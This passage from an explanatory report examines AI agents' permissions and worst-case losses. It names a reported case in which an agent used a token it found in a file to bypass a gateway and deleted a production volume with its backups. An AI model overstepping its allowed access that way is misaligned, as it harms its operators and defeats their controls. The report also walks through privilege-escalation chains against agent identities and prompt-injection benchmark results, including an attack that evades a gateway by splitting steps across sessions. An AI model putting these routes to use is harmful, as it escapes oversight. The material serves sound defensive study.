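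Google Workspace has a similar arrangement called domain-wide delegation. An administrator authorises a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, for a list of scopes. The program can then request an access token to act as any user in the organisation without asking them. With the gmail.readonly scope, each token gives read access to one mailbox, but the program can request a token for every employee.

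If each of the 1,000 employees has one mailbox, the counts are:

| Authority | Example scope | Who can approve it | Mailboxes within reach |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Delegated permission for one user | Mail.Read | The user or an administrator | 1 |
| Application permission | Mail.Read | An administrator | 1,000 |
| Google domain-wide delegation | gmail.readonly | An administrator | 1,000 |

A delegated permission exposes more accounts as more people use the agent. If 300 employees connect their accounts, the agent's host holds 300 refresh tokens, and an attacker who controls the host can read all 300 mailboxes.

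A delegated token can also affect the whole organisation if the user is an administrator. For example, a Global Administrator can manage every account and setting in a company's Microsoft directory. If she grants an agent permission to manage roles in her name, the agent is limited only by that permission and her own access, which covers almost everything in the directory.

### Scoring a permission by what it creates

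Adding a key to an application does no damage by itself. An analyst who considers only reading, deleting and spending would put the loss at zero, even if the key gives its holder control of the payroll system. The estimate should include whatever the new access permits:

| Permission | What its holder can create | What the estimate should include |
|---|---|---|
| Add credentials to an application | A new secret for that application | Everything the application may do |
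| Approve applications | New permissions for an application the holder controls | Everything those permissions allow |
| Assign roles | A new administrator | Everything that administrator may do |
| Reset passwords | A login to someone else's account | Everything that person can open |

Some of these permissions give an agent less than total control. The loss is small if the agent can add a secret only to an application that reads one meeting-room calendar, but when it can add secrets to every application, the analyst has to find the most powerful one.

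The company may not have written that application. Datadog Security Labs found that someone with an application administrator's rights could add a credential to an application supplied by Microsoft. That application could add a new login domain to the company's directory, which the person could use to gain Global Administrator access. Datadog later observed that this method no longer worked.

The invented agent shows how much one such permission can change. Suppose its company uses Microsoft Entra for staff logins, and employees who replace their phones often lose the app that produces their login codes. An administrator gives the agent permission to issue temporary access passes, short codes that employees can use to sign in without a password or phone. This permission alone doesn't let anyone read mail, change code or spend money, so its direct loss is zero.

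The calculation needs one new rule:

- With permission to issue access passes, one can obtain any employee's login.

In the first pass through the rules, the attacker obtains the login of the engineer who approves releases. If the deployment service accepts work logins, that login and the repository token reopen the deployment route to the two stored secrets. The losses, in thousands of dollars, are:

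| Outcome | Without the permission | With it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared mailbox copied | 200 | 200 |
| Code published and deleted | 300 | 300 |
| Logs copied | 50 | 50 |
| Unfinished release causes outage | 100 | 100 |
| Customer database copied | – | 2,000 |
| Customer database and backups deleted | – | 3,000 |
| Payment fraud, including refunds | 20 | 500 |
| Employees' own mailboxes read | – | Not estimated |
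| **Composite exposure** | **670** | **At least 6,150** |

Requiring a phone code at the Entra login would not prevent this, because the pass replaces the code. A code that the deployment service checks itself would help, as long as the attacker could not reset it with the engineer's work account.

The company could also put a small program between the agent and Entra to issue passes only to listed employees. The list would have to leave out engineers, administrators and finance staff. The database losses would then disappear and fraud would return to 20, but an attacker could still read the listed employees' mail.

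### Midnight Blizzard

An intrusion at Microsoft followed a chain of this kind, though it did not involve an AI agent. Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024 and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft, 2024), a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attack began in a test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's directory of users and applications in Entra, and a company can have several.

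1. The attackers guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. They tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, through home internet connections, to avoid triggering alarms.
2. From that account, they found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created new OAuth applications, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
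4. They used the test application to grant the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service.

The test application was dangerous because it could give other applications access to mail. An analyst who looked only for applications that read mail could have missed it. Creating new applications also helped the attackers keep their access, since Microsoft notes that attackers can do so through OAuth applications even if they lose the account they first compromised.

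Microsoft's account does not name the test application's permissions, but outside analysts have tried to infer them from what the attackers did. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* concludes that the application could manage other applications and grant them permissions. The conclusion that it could manage other applications assumes that the attackers would have avoided creating applications in a closely monitored environment. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance suggests that the application could either grant permissions or assign roles. Every permission proposed in the two analyses would let its holder create more access.

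Microsoft wrote in 2024 that if the same team set up the test tenant again, its current policies would require a second login step. That step makes a guessed password much less useful, but it does not limit what an old application can do. To limit that, Microsoft advised customers to review applications that act without a user and remove mail permissions they no longer need. It also recommended restricting applications to specific mailboxes. If an agent sorts one shared mailbox in an organisation of 1,000 people, this restriction could reduce its reach from 1,000 mailboxes to one.

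Since August 2025, Microsoft's default policy has stopped ordinary users from approving certain permissions, such as Files.Read.All, for outside applications, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Microsoft later extended the policy to more permissions for mail and Teams content. It does not affect organisations with their own consent policy. The change would probably not have stopped Midnight Blizzard, because the attackers obtained the mailbox role through an application that could already grant it.

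### One blueprint, many agents

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities in a company's directory. Datadog Security Labs' three-part series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains how this can put many agents behind one credential. Each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that holds the service's settings and login credentials. A company can make up to 250 identities from one blueprint in each tenant, and each identity can have its own permissions and its own user account with a mailbox.

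An ordinary application has only one identity per tenant, but a blueprint used to its limit in four tenants could have 1,000 agent identities and 1,000 user accounts.

The agents have no credentials of their own. To act as one, a program logs in with the blueprint's credential and names the agent. Entra returns an intermediate token, and the program exchanges it for an access token with that agent's permissions. This gives two rules:

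- With permission to add credentials to a blueprint, one can obtain a working credential for it.
- With a blueprint's credential, one can obtain the access of every agent made from it, in every tenant that uses it.

Under this design, nobody can add a credential to an individual agent, so an attacker who gains control of one agent's directory entry cannot create a login for it. But the blueprint's reach grows whenever anyone gives one of its agents a new permission, even in another company.

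An attacker can also create new agents. Compass Security (2026), a security testing firm, found that a blueprint could always create agents in any tenant where an administrator had accepted it. Those agents can inherit permissions that the administrator approved for the blueprint. The inherited permissions do not appear on the agent's directory entry, so the analyst must also check the blueprint and its approvals. Microsoft notes that if the blueprint allows all permissions for a service, its agents automatically inherit any granted later.

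According to Datadog, agents can inherit only delegated permissions, but in Compass Security's test a new agent inherited an application permission to modify other applications. Because these accounts conflict, an analyst should create a test agent and check which permissions its token contains.

### A takeover across two tenants

Datadog's second article, *Entra Agent ID* (2026), shows how an attacker could use a blueprint to move from a parent company to its subsidiary. The researchers built both tenants for the test. They created a blueprint called People Team Agents in the parent's tenant and made an agent from it in the subsidiary's. The agent helped employees who had lost access to their accounts, so it could issue temporary access passes.

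The simulated attacker began with an account in the parent's tenant that had the Agent ID Administrator role, which let the attacker add a secret to the blueprint. The blueprint had no agents in that tenant, so an analyst who studied only the parent company might have given it a low score. The attacker then found the subsidiary's name in the address of a guest account, and the new secret also worked in the subsidiary's tenant.

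With the secret, the attacker could act as the subsidiary's agent, issue a pass for an administrator's account and use the pass to sign in. The account had the Global Administrator role, so the attacker then controlled the whole subsidiary tenant. Nobody at the subsidiary had changed a permission or approved anything new, and its administrators could not see the secret because the parent's tenant stored it.

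The test shows that the chain works, not that it is common, because the researchers chose the agent's permission and gave the attacker an administrator role. Before the attack, the subsidiary could have written this worst-case statement:

*With the permission to issue access passes that our agent holds, whoever controls the parent company's blueprint can sign in as any of our administrators and copy or delete everything in our tenant; we might not notice for weeks, and could disable the agent but not recall what they had copied.*

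The subsidiary could have reduced the agent's permission, or made its own blueprint to gain control of the credential. In the third article of the series, Datadog Security Labs recommends using a local blueprint where possible, and replacing secrets with certificates or with logins that another trusted service confirms. Replacing secrets makes a credential harder to leak, but would not stop someone who can add a new secret to the blueprint.

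### What Microsoft blocks, and what it has changed

Microsoft prevents administrators from giving agents many powerful roles and permissions, including the Global Administrator role. When Compass Security tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions, Microsoft blocked 97 of them. The 944 it allowed included six that Compass Security considered dangerous. These results contradict Microsoft's documentation, which claims that "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents".

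Some of the six allowed permissions had much the same effect as blocked ones. Microsoft blocked Application.ReadWrite.All but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which can still be used to add credentials to existing applications. Another allowed permission let an agent assign roles. Compass Security gave an agent this permission, then used the agent from the blueprint owner's account to make that owner a Global Administrator. A blocklist protects a company only if it includes every permission that can create the same access.

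Microsoft lists AI Administrator among the roles that agents may hold. In Compass Security's tests, that role could add credentials to blueprints. An agent with the role might therefore take over other agents whose blueprints its company controls. Compass Security does not report testing this with an agent, so a company should test it on disposable identities before giving an agent the role.

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone with Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role take over applications unrelated to agents by making themselves an owner of the application's identity, then adding a credential to it. Silverfort, which sells identity-security software, reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April.

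About 99% of tenants among Silverfort's customers had at least one privileged application identity, so an attacker exploiting the flaw could have found a powerful target in almost any tenant. However, few of these customers had assigned the role, and they are not a random sample of companies.

The fix did not remove the role's power over blueprints. Datadog's simulated attacker used that power in an article published that June. Datadog's series mentions no response from Microsoft, and its July article reports that administrators could still give agents permissions to change any user's login credentials. The July article also quotes a Microsoft notice that all risk detections for agents were offline, so a company could not yet rely on them to detect attacks sooner.

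Administrators must now approve delegated permissions for individual agents in advance instead of relying on users to accept them, according to Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an automated summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This later change would not break the chain that Datadog demonstrated, which used application permissions that an administrator had already approved.

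### Agents that act as their makers

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents with little or no programming. An agent's builder, called its maker, can connect its tools to other services with her own login. According to Microsoft, when a colleague uses that agent, it presents the maker's credentials to those services instead of the colleague's. The agent can then become a confused deputy, using the maker's authority for someone who lacks it.

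BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of an agent that answers questions in Slack about Jira tickets. The agent's maker can read every ticket. If she connects the agent to Jira with her own login and makes it available to everyone in Slack, guest contractors may be able to read tickets that Jira would not show them.

Microsoft (2026) warns that every user of such an agent "inherits the maker's permissions". For someone who can only chat with the agent, those permissions are an upper limit, because its tools also restrict what it can do. If its only Jira tool reads tickets, a contractor cannot use it to delete them. A colleague who can edit the agent may be able to change its tools while it keeps using the maker's login. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) therefore treats permission to edit an agent as potentially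 more powerful than permission to use it.

If a tool uses the maker's login, people with fewer rights may be able to use the maker's access by running or editing the agent. The risk is greatest when the maker also turns off authentication for the agent, because anyone with the link can then use that access. The agent's reach can also grow without anyone editing it. If the maker moves to the finance department and receives access to more records, the agent may be able to open them too.

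Accounts differ on how often makers choose this arrangement unintentionally. According to Microsoft's February 2026 article, tools use the user's own credentials by default, but certain tools default to the maker's login. BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio often selected the maker's credentials. An analyst should check each tool's connection. Microsoft supplies queries that list published agents using their makers' logins.

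Administrators can avoid the problem by selecting only "End-user credentials" under "Control maker credential options" in the Power Platform admin center. Copilot Studio allows both maker and end-user credentials by default. With only end-user credentials allowed, every tool in the chosen environment (a managed group of agents and data) requires each user to sign in with their own account. In the Jira example, a contractor could read only the tickets that Jira already lets her open.

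The change takes effect immediately for existing agents. Agents that run on a schedule stop working because no user is present to sign in. A company that needs such an agent could keep it in a separate environment that few people can use, and connect it through a dedicated account instead of an employee's. The agent would still hold a stored login, but its access would not change when an employee was promoted.

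Microsoft began testing the setting publicly in September 2025 and, according to a notice reproduced by the IT company itelio, scheduled its general release for 25 August 2026. Microsoft also planned a check that would stop makers from sharing agents that rely on the makers' own credentials. Microsoft's *RM566873* (2026) listed this check as still in development in July, with general release scheduled for September. Until an administrator confirms that either protection is active in the company's environments, the worst-case statement should assume that anyone who can use the agent can use its maker's access.

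BloodHound's extension for Microsoft agents can map some of these routes. According to Shamir, it links an agent to its maker only after confirming that the agent does not use the caller's own login. It leaves out several relationships that SpecterOps cannot yet collect reliably, including who else can use a maker's connection. This avoids false alarms, but analysts have to add the missing relationships by hand.

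## Published scores and limits for agents, and how they tested

An analyst can take hours to trace every route from an agent's credentials to a loss, but software that allows or refuses the agent's requests has to decide almost immediately. Several papers from the second half of 2026 propose scores and limits that such software can apply automatically. Some of them use "blast radius" for quantities that differ considerably from a worst-case loss.

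### Scoring a resource from 0 to 1

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a score to each resource an agent might use, such as a document or a database. With the default weights, the formula is:

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Scope reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, irreversibility reflects how hard it would be to undo the damage in the time the company allows for recovery, and sensitivity reflects how confidential the data is. For a production database, the score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88. For a customer's personal record, it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.72. Muruaga gives five examples:

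| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| User's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The order is sensible, but the scores are not proportional to losses. The database scores only about six times as high as the calendar entry, although copying and deleting the customer database would cost the invented agent's company $5 million and a wrong calendar entry might waste a few minutes. *Bounded Agents* does not test whether misuse of higher-scoring resources causes greater losses.

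Credentials are a bigger problem for the formula, and none of the five examples is a credential. Suppose the invented company scores the database administrator's password as an entry in its secret store. The password belongs to one account, so its scope is 0.1. An engineer can replace it within minutes, so its irreversibility is also 0.1. Even with the maximum sensitivity of 1.0, it scores 0.28, which is lower than the score for a shared team document. A limit of 0.5 would keep the agent out of the database but let it read the password, which an attacker could use from another computer.

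The company can correct this by scoring the password at least as high as anything it gives access to, in this case 0.88. But someone must first trace what the password gives access to, and the score was meant to make that work unnecessary.

*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that investigate cloud accounts, describes blast-radius rankings as "properties of a population, not of a resource", because they depend on every grant in the account, including wildcards and the policies attached to resources. Two coding agents given this kind of task ran out of budget before they had covered everything. In the answers that disclosed a sample, they had inspected roughly 40 resources of a type and generalised from those. A company that asks an agent to score its resources should therefore check how many the agent examined.

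### A budget that shrinks at each delegation

Muruaga uses the scores to limit agents that pass work to other agents. A main agent might ask a sub-agent to search a mailbox, and the sub-agent might pass part of that work to a helper. Every tool call goes through a gateway, a program outside the model that can block the call. The gateway also tracks a budget for the session, with separate limits on the total blast score, the number of delegations, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of domains and computing cost.

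By default, the ceiling on the blast score falls by 30% each time one agent delegates to another. An agent can use a resource only if the resource is within its permissions and the score fits the remaining budget. If the main agent has a ceiling of 1.00 and has spent nothing, the limits for the five example resources are:

| Agent | Ceiling | Resources that fit |
|---|---:|---|
| Main agent | 1.000 | All five |
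| Sub-agent | 0.700 | Team document, calendar entry |
| Sub-agent's helper | 0.490 | Team document, calendar entry |
| Helper's own helper | 0.343 | Calendar entry |

Whatever the main agent has used also counts against the sub-agent's budget. If the main agent had already used 0.40 to open the team document, the sub-agent would have 0.30 left and could use only the calendar entry.

Muruaga proves that reach cannot grow along such a chain. Let Rᵢ be the resources that agent i has permission to use, βᵢ its ceiling, and cᵢ the amount already spent. The resources it can still use are:

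BRᵢ = {r ∈ Rᵢ : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − cᵢ}

The proof compares each agent with the one that delegated to it, agent i − 1:

1. Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁, because the gateway gives an agent only those permissions that both its role and the delegating agent have.
2. βᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁, because ceilings never rise.
3. cᵢ ≥ cᵢ₋₁, because an agent inherits the amount already spent.
4. The remaining budget, βᵢ − cᵢ, is therefore no larger than βᵢ₋₁ − cᵢ₋₁.
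5. Anything agent i can use is therefore something agent i − 1 could use, so BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁.

The same argument applies at every delegation, so the result holds for a chain of any length. The first step would have helped with Amazon's AgentCore, where an attacker could call an internal agent to use its stronger role. Under Muruaga's rule, the internal agent would have had only the permissions that the calling agent also had.

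The proof assumes that the gateway is secure, that every action passes through it, and that each resource has the same score for every agent in the chain. PocketOS's agent would have violated the second assumption, because it found a token in a file and used it to call Railway directly. The proof also places no limit on the first agent. If the main agent can delete the production database and the company sets ceilings that do not fall from one agent to the next, every agent below it may be able to delete the database too.

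Adding the scores can also give odd results. Seven different calendar entries together score 7 × 0.14 = 0.98, which is more than the production database's score. A budget of 1.00 would stop an assistant from changing an eighth meeting but would let it open the database if it had done nothing else.

### Forbidden combinations

A score for a single resource cannot represent a joint rule, such as the one that lets the invented agent release hostile code by using its repository and chat tokens together. Muruaga handles joint rules separately, with a list of actions that an agent may not combine. For example, an agent that has read a confidential document may not email an outsider. The gateway records each type of action in the session and blocks a request that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying the text into a new file and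 sending that file.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list of forbidden pairs, and the gateway checks requests one at a time. If the gateway checked two requests simultaneously, it could allow both actions in a forbidden pair because neither would be on record yet.

The gateway can also allow a restricted pair of actions if the user's declared task authorises both. For example, a request to summarise a confidential contract and email the summary to a client authorises both reading and sending.

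Suppose the invented company has removed the log role's access to secrets and now forbids its agent to change code and approve a deployment in the same session. The composite exposure would fall from 6,150 to 670 (in thousands of dollars) only if the attacker were limited to one session and so couldn't use the joint rule. The gateway's record restarts with each session, so an attacker could plant the code while the agent fixes a bug on Monday and approve it while the agent posts an update on Tuesday. The composite exposure therefore remains 6,150 unless the company keeps the record across sessions or moves the approval out of the agent's reach.

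### Distance across an organisation

Parisel measures how far apart two actions are in a company's structure. The structure is a tree, with the whole company at the top, divisions and departments below it, and individual resources at the bottom. For actions on two different resources, the distance is:

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the lowest part of the tree that contains both resources, counting the whole company as depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that reflects sensitivity, which covers confidentiality, integrity (whether someone could wrongly change the data) and authority to approve access.

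If the two resources share only the company as a whole, D is 0 and the distance is F × 1/2, or between 0.5 and 1. If they belong to the same division, D is 1 and the distance is F × 1/8, or between 0.125 and 0.25. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering are in the same division, so a payment record and a software signing key with multipliers of 1.75 are 0.219 apart. A resource in the legal department, which is in another division, is 0.875 from the signing key.

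Each extra level of shared structure divides the distance by four, and sensitivity can at most double it, so structure always outweighs sensitivity in the ranking. For example, two lunch menus in different divisions are at least 0.5 apart, while a payroll system and a customer database in the same division are at most 0.25 apart.

Parisel states that the distance is "not an operation-severity metric". The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. At PocketOS, the production volume also contained its backups. If the tree listed that volume as one resource, the formula would give zero for the access that let the agent delete the volume and its backups. The distance measures how much of the organisation an agent's permissions span, but an agent can do severe damage within a very small part of it.

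The span is more useful for examining several agents together. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads or if they can exchange messages. Messages count as influence in both directions because even a reply to a request can contain planted instructions. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if such contact exists and the distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold set by the company. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything agents along these arrows can do.

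The model also checks for agents that could defeat an approval process. Suppose one agent writes a risk report and another reads it before deciding whether to release funds to the first. The first agent cannot approve its own request, but a false report might lead the second to approve it. The model classifies this as decision manipulation.

The threshold can hide this kind of arrangement. In Parisel's example, the threshold is 0.219, but engineering resources are at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625 apart because Engineering is at depth 2. Two agents that work only in engineering would therefore have no arrow between them, even if one wrote code and the other approved its release. Setting the threshold to zero would include them, but it would also add many more arrows to review. Parisel works through an invented company but does not test the method on a real one or measure how often its warnings are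 correct.

### Inserting the attack directly

More evidence supports Muruaga's forbidden combinations and other checks. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks. Many models resist some of these attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the gateway prevented the damage. Muruaga therefore inserted the attacker's tool call into the run after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model.

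The experiment covered 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, each run with and without the gateway's checks. Muruaga ran a simpler test on InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, to see whether the rules would refuse the attacker's call. No model made decisions in that test, so every attack counted as successful without the checks.

| Test and type of attack | Success without checks | Success with checks |
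|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The forbidden combinations stopped most attempts to send data or money out. Destruction and manipulation fell mainly because the gateway compared each action with the task the user had declared. For example, it would refuse to delete a file if the user had asked only for a summary.

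In 14 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, the agent read something and then deleted a file, a combination missing from the list. The 4.0% is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, not an attacker's chance of success on each attempt, because someone who found the missing combination could use it every time.

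The protection works only if the list is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. On a third set of attacks, Agent Security Bench, removing a pair raised the success rate of disruptive attacks from 0% to 100%. A company writing its own list would not have a benchmark to show what it had left out.

The 60.4% for direct harm reflects attacks that the checks cannot cover even with a complete list, because each attack needs only one action, of a type the agent is allowed to take. If the invented agent may issue refunds, the gateway will not detect a false one. The payment company's cap keeps the worst case for the payments key at 20, with or without the gateway.

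Muruaga's paper reports 3,154 test instances, not all of them attacks. They include 949 runs that measured how well agents completed their tasks and 99 scenarios that checked the rules for delegation, budgets and approvals. All 99 scenarios produced the expected result, which shows that the program follows its rules but not that the blast scores are right.

Muruaga, an independent researcher and the only author, also designed the 23 named attacks meant to defeat the system. The system stopped all but one, which split its steps between two sessions. Muruaga had predicted this failure, but an outside team might have found others. The code and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the work.

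Muruaga also compared the checks with Progent, an earlier system for writing rules about agents' tool calls. Both reduced successful attacks to zero in the domains tested, and agents completed 1.6 percentage points more of their tasks under Progent. The result therefore supports enforcing rules outside the model, but not Muruaga's design in particular.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Without the checks, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% of user tasks in the AgentDojo test. In the strict setting, the gateway refused every action that required human approval, and completion fell by 13.9 percentage points, to about 70%. In the interactive setting, the test simulated a person who approved those actions, and completion was about 76%, 8.6 points lower than without the checks.

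In the interactive setting, travel tasks succeeded as often with the checks as without them, while success on Slack tasks fell by 13 points. Real approvers would also take time and might refuse legitimate requests, so a company's task success rate could fall by more than 8.6 points. The checks themselves took less than a millisecond on an otherwise idle computer, not counting network delays.

### Choosing permissions for each task

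A company can also limit an agent to the permissions its current task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that reads the user's request and predicts which permissions the agent will need. The agent receives a permission only if its department is allowed to have it, the prediction includes it, and no rule forbids the combination.

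The test used 600 written requests for a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing an outsider. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31. The main measure is the share of that total removed, compared with an agent that always has every permission.

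| Permissions granted | Share of weighted permissions removed |
|---|---:|
| Everything the department may use | 27.9% |
| Only those predicted for the task | 84.2% |
| Those that pass both checks | 84.4% |

The difference between 27.9% and 84.4% suggests that a department's permissions are a poor match for any single task. However, the measure also counts permissions that the system wrongly removes, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the test, the prediction left out at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the combined checks did so in 23%.

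Before the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both. The alternative, a general-purpose model from 2025 called Claude Haiku 4.5, left out a necessary permission in 11% of tasks at its main setting. But it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for Noyan's model at the same setting.

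Rules against combining permissions had no additional effect here, because the prediction had already removed every forbidden pair. When Noyan applied the rules without the prediction, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one permission in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends enforcing the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, as Muruaga's gateway does, but did not test this.

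Every request in the test was legitimate, so the test did not cover requests influenced by an attacker. Noyan expects the system to grant too much access for such requests. A hijacked agent cannot change a request after the system has read it, but a user might paste hostile text into a request before then.

### Borrowing permissions for a limited time

It is hard to predict every permission an agent will need because it may discover halfway through a task that it needs another one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes giving the agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it request more as it works. The agent's owner sets an outer limit on what it can request, called the envelope, and each extra permission is a lease that expires automatically.

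Holding a lease costs points from a budget that refills over time. In the paper's example, a read permission has a weight of 1 and a write permission a weight of 3. Leases last at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The cost per minute is the total weight multiplied by a factor that rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

φ is the fraction of the combination already present. One combination is untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or make external changes. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third regardless of the budget. Repeated requests also count more against the budget.

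The agent can see these point rates before it chooses an action. In one example, it has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 points a minute. Write access adds a way to change something public, which brings the total weight to 4 and the multiplier to 3, so holding both read and write access uses 12 points a minute. An agent that reads first, borrows write access for six minutes and then returns both permissions uses 93 points. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

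In the paper's second example, an agent receives a planted instruction to collect and publish private code. It leases access to eight private repositories, one per minute, before its limit prevents a ninth lease. When it tries to publish the code through a pull request (a proposed code change), the system blocks it because the session already contains untrusted text and private data. The block remains after the leases expire because the private code may still be in the agent's context.

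In this example, the forbidden combination prevents publication, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read. The agent can still access each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, which is long enough to copy most repositories. With a full budget of 600 points that refills by 5 a minute, the proven limit over an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 unit-minutes, such as 15 read permissions held for the whole hour. The paper says this limits exposure rather than harm, and recommends requiring approval for each use of any permission whose misuse can't be undone.

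The guarantees hold only if every route to a resource passes through the system that issues the leases. They would not cover a token left in a file or kept by a tool provider. Someone must also correctly label which tools handle private data or can send information out. The researchers generated both examples with a short simulation and present them as illustrations, not experimental results. Nobody has yet shown that real agents would choose cheaper permissions when they see the prices.

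### What the numbers say about possible losses

None of the four papers calculates composite exposure, which depends on which routes are open and what each one leads to:

| Paper | What it measures | What a loss estimate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | Share of simulated attacks that succeed | The cost of an attack that succeeds |
| Parisel | Organisational distance between actions | The harm each action can do |
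| Noyan | Share of weighted permissions removed | What the remaining permissions can open |
| *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* | Permissions held, multiplied by time | How much an attacker can do in that time |

Removing most of an agent's permissions can leave its composite exposure unchanged. This happened at the invented company when it stopped the log role from reading secrets, because the deployment route still led to the same ones. By contrast, requiring an engineer to approve the agent's code reduced composite exposure by 89%, but would hardly affect Noyan's measure because the agent would keep all five credentials.

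Muruaga's experiment comes closest to testing a limit on blast radius, because the inserted attacks do not depend on the model behaving well. If the gateway prevents any agent from reading customer records and then emailing an outsider, an analyst can remove that route from the calculation for a single session. The route belongs back in the calculation if the attacker could use two sessions, or if the agent has another way to send the records out.

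Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorising agents' actions. They name two main unsolved problems, which are enforcing permissions while an agent is running and limiting the combined harm from its requests. Services usually check one request at a time, and an agent can do considerable harm through requests that are each permitted.

### Whether narrow permissions leave agents uninformed

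An agent with too few permissions may reach wrong conclusions as well as work slowly. Suppose an agent investigating why the stock-control service keeps crashing can read the service's logs but not the record of recent deployments. It might blame a database fault when the real cause is a release from that morning. An engineer would then spend hours on the wrong problem. If the agent had refused the task, she would at least have known that something was missing.

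Jarmak's review of research and practitioners' records gives this objection some indirect support. It finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the surrounding system. Permissions are part of that system, but the review does not show how often narrow permissions are to blame.

Muruaga's and Noyan's experiments provide firmer evidence that restrictions hinder agents' work, but neither separated tasks that stopped from tasks in which the agent continued to a wrong conclusion. A company could test whether narrow permissions lead to wrong conclusions by giving the same solved faults to two agents, one with the narrow permissions and one with wider read access, and comparing their diagnoses with the known causes.

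If the company grants read and write access separately, the invented agent can have wide access to information without being able to change much. For example, it can see the deployment record but not deploy anything. Wide read access is still dangerous if the agent also reads messages from strangers and can post in public, as Noma's GitHub test showed. The company could therefore use one agent to handle customers' email and another to handle faults. The second could read widely as long as it received no text from outsiders and could not send anything out. Logs often contain text that customers typed, so the company would have to filter or check them before that agent read them.

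Firm limits can let an agent do more without supervision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says that tighter containment reduces what an agent can do, but recommends the tightest containment that still lets it finish its task. It also notes that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage. Without the sandbox, a cautious user might approve each command, which would slow the agent down much more than the sandbox does.

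A company can also widen an agent's permissions gradually. Jarmak suggests doing this one type of action at a time, without treating success with one type as evidence about another. If the invented agent repeatedly misdiagnoses faults because it cannot see deployments, the company has a reason to let it read the deployment record, but not to let it issue larger refunds.

The company can compare the cost of a restriction with the loss it prevents. Suppose the hypothetical agent does 100 tasks a week, and 21 of them need a permission it lacks. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each one, the restriction takes up 3.5 hours a week. At $5,000 for a 40-hour week, that costs about $23,000 a year. If the restriction lowers the composite exposure from $6.15 million to $670,000, it prevents a possible loss of $5.48 million. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is more than about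 0.4% a year.

Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but the company only has to judge whether it is above or below one in 240. The calculation leaves out wrong diagnoses, which could cost more than the delays. If they cost another $100,000 a year, the break-even chance would rise to about 2.2%, or one in 45, and the company would have a much better reason to give the agent wider read access.
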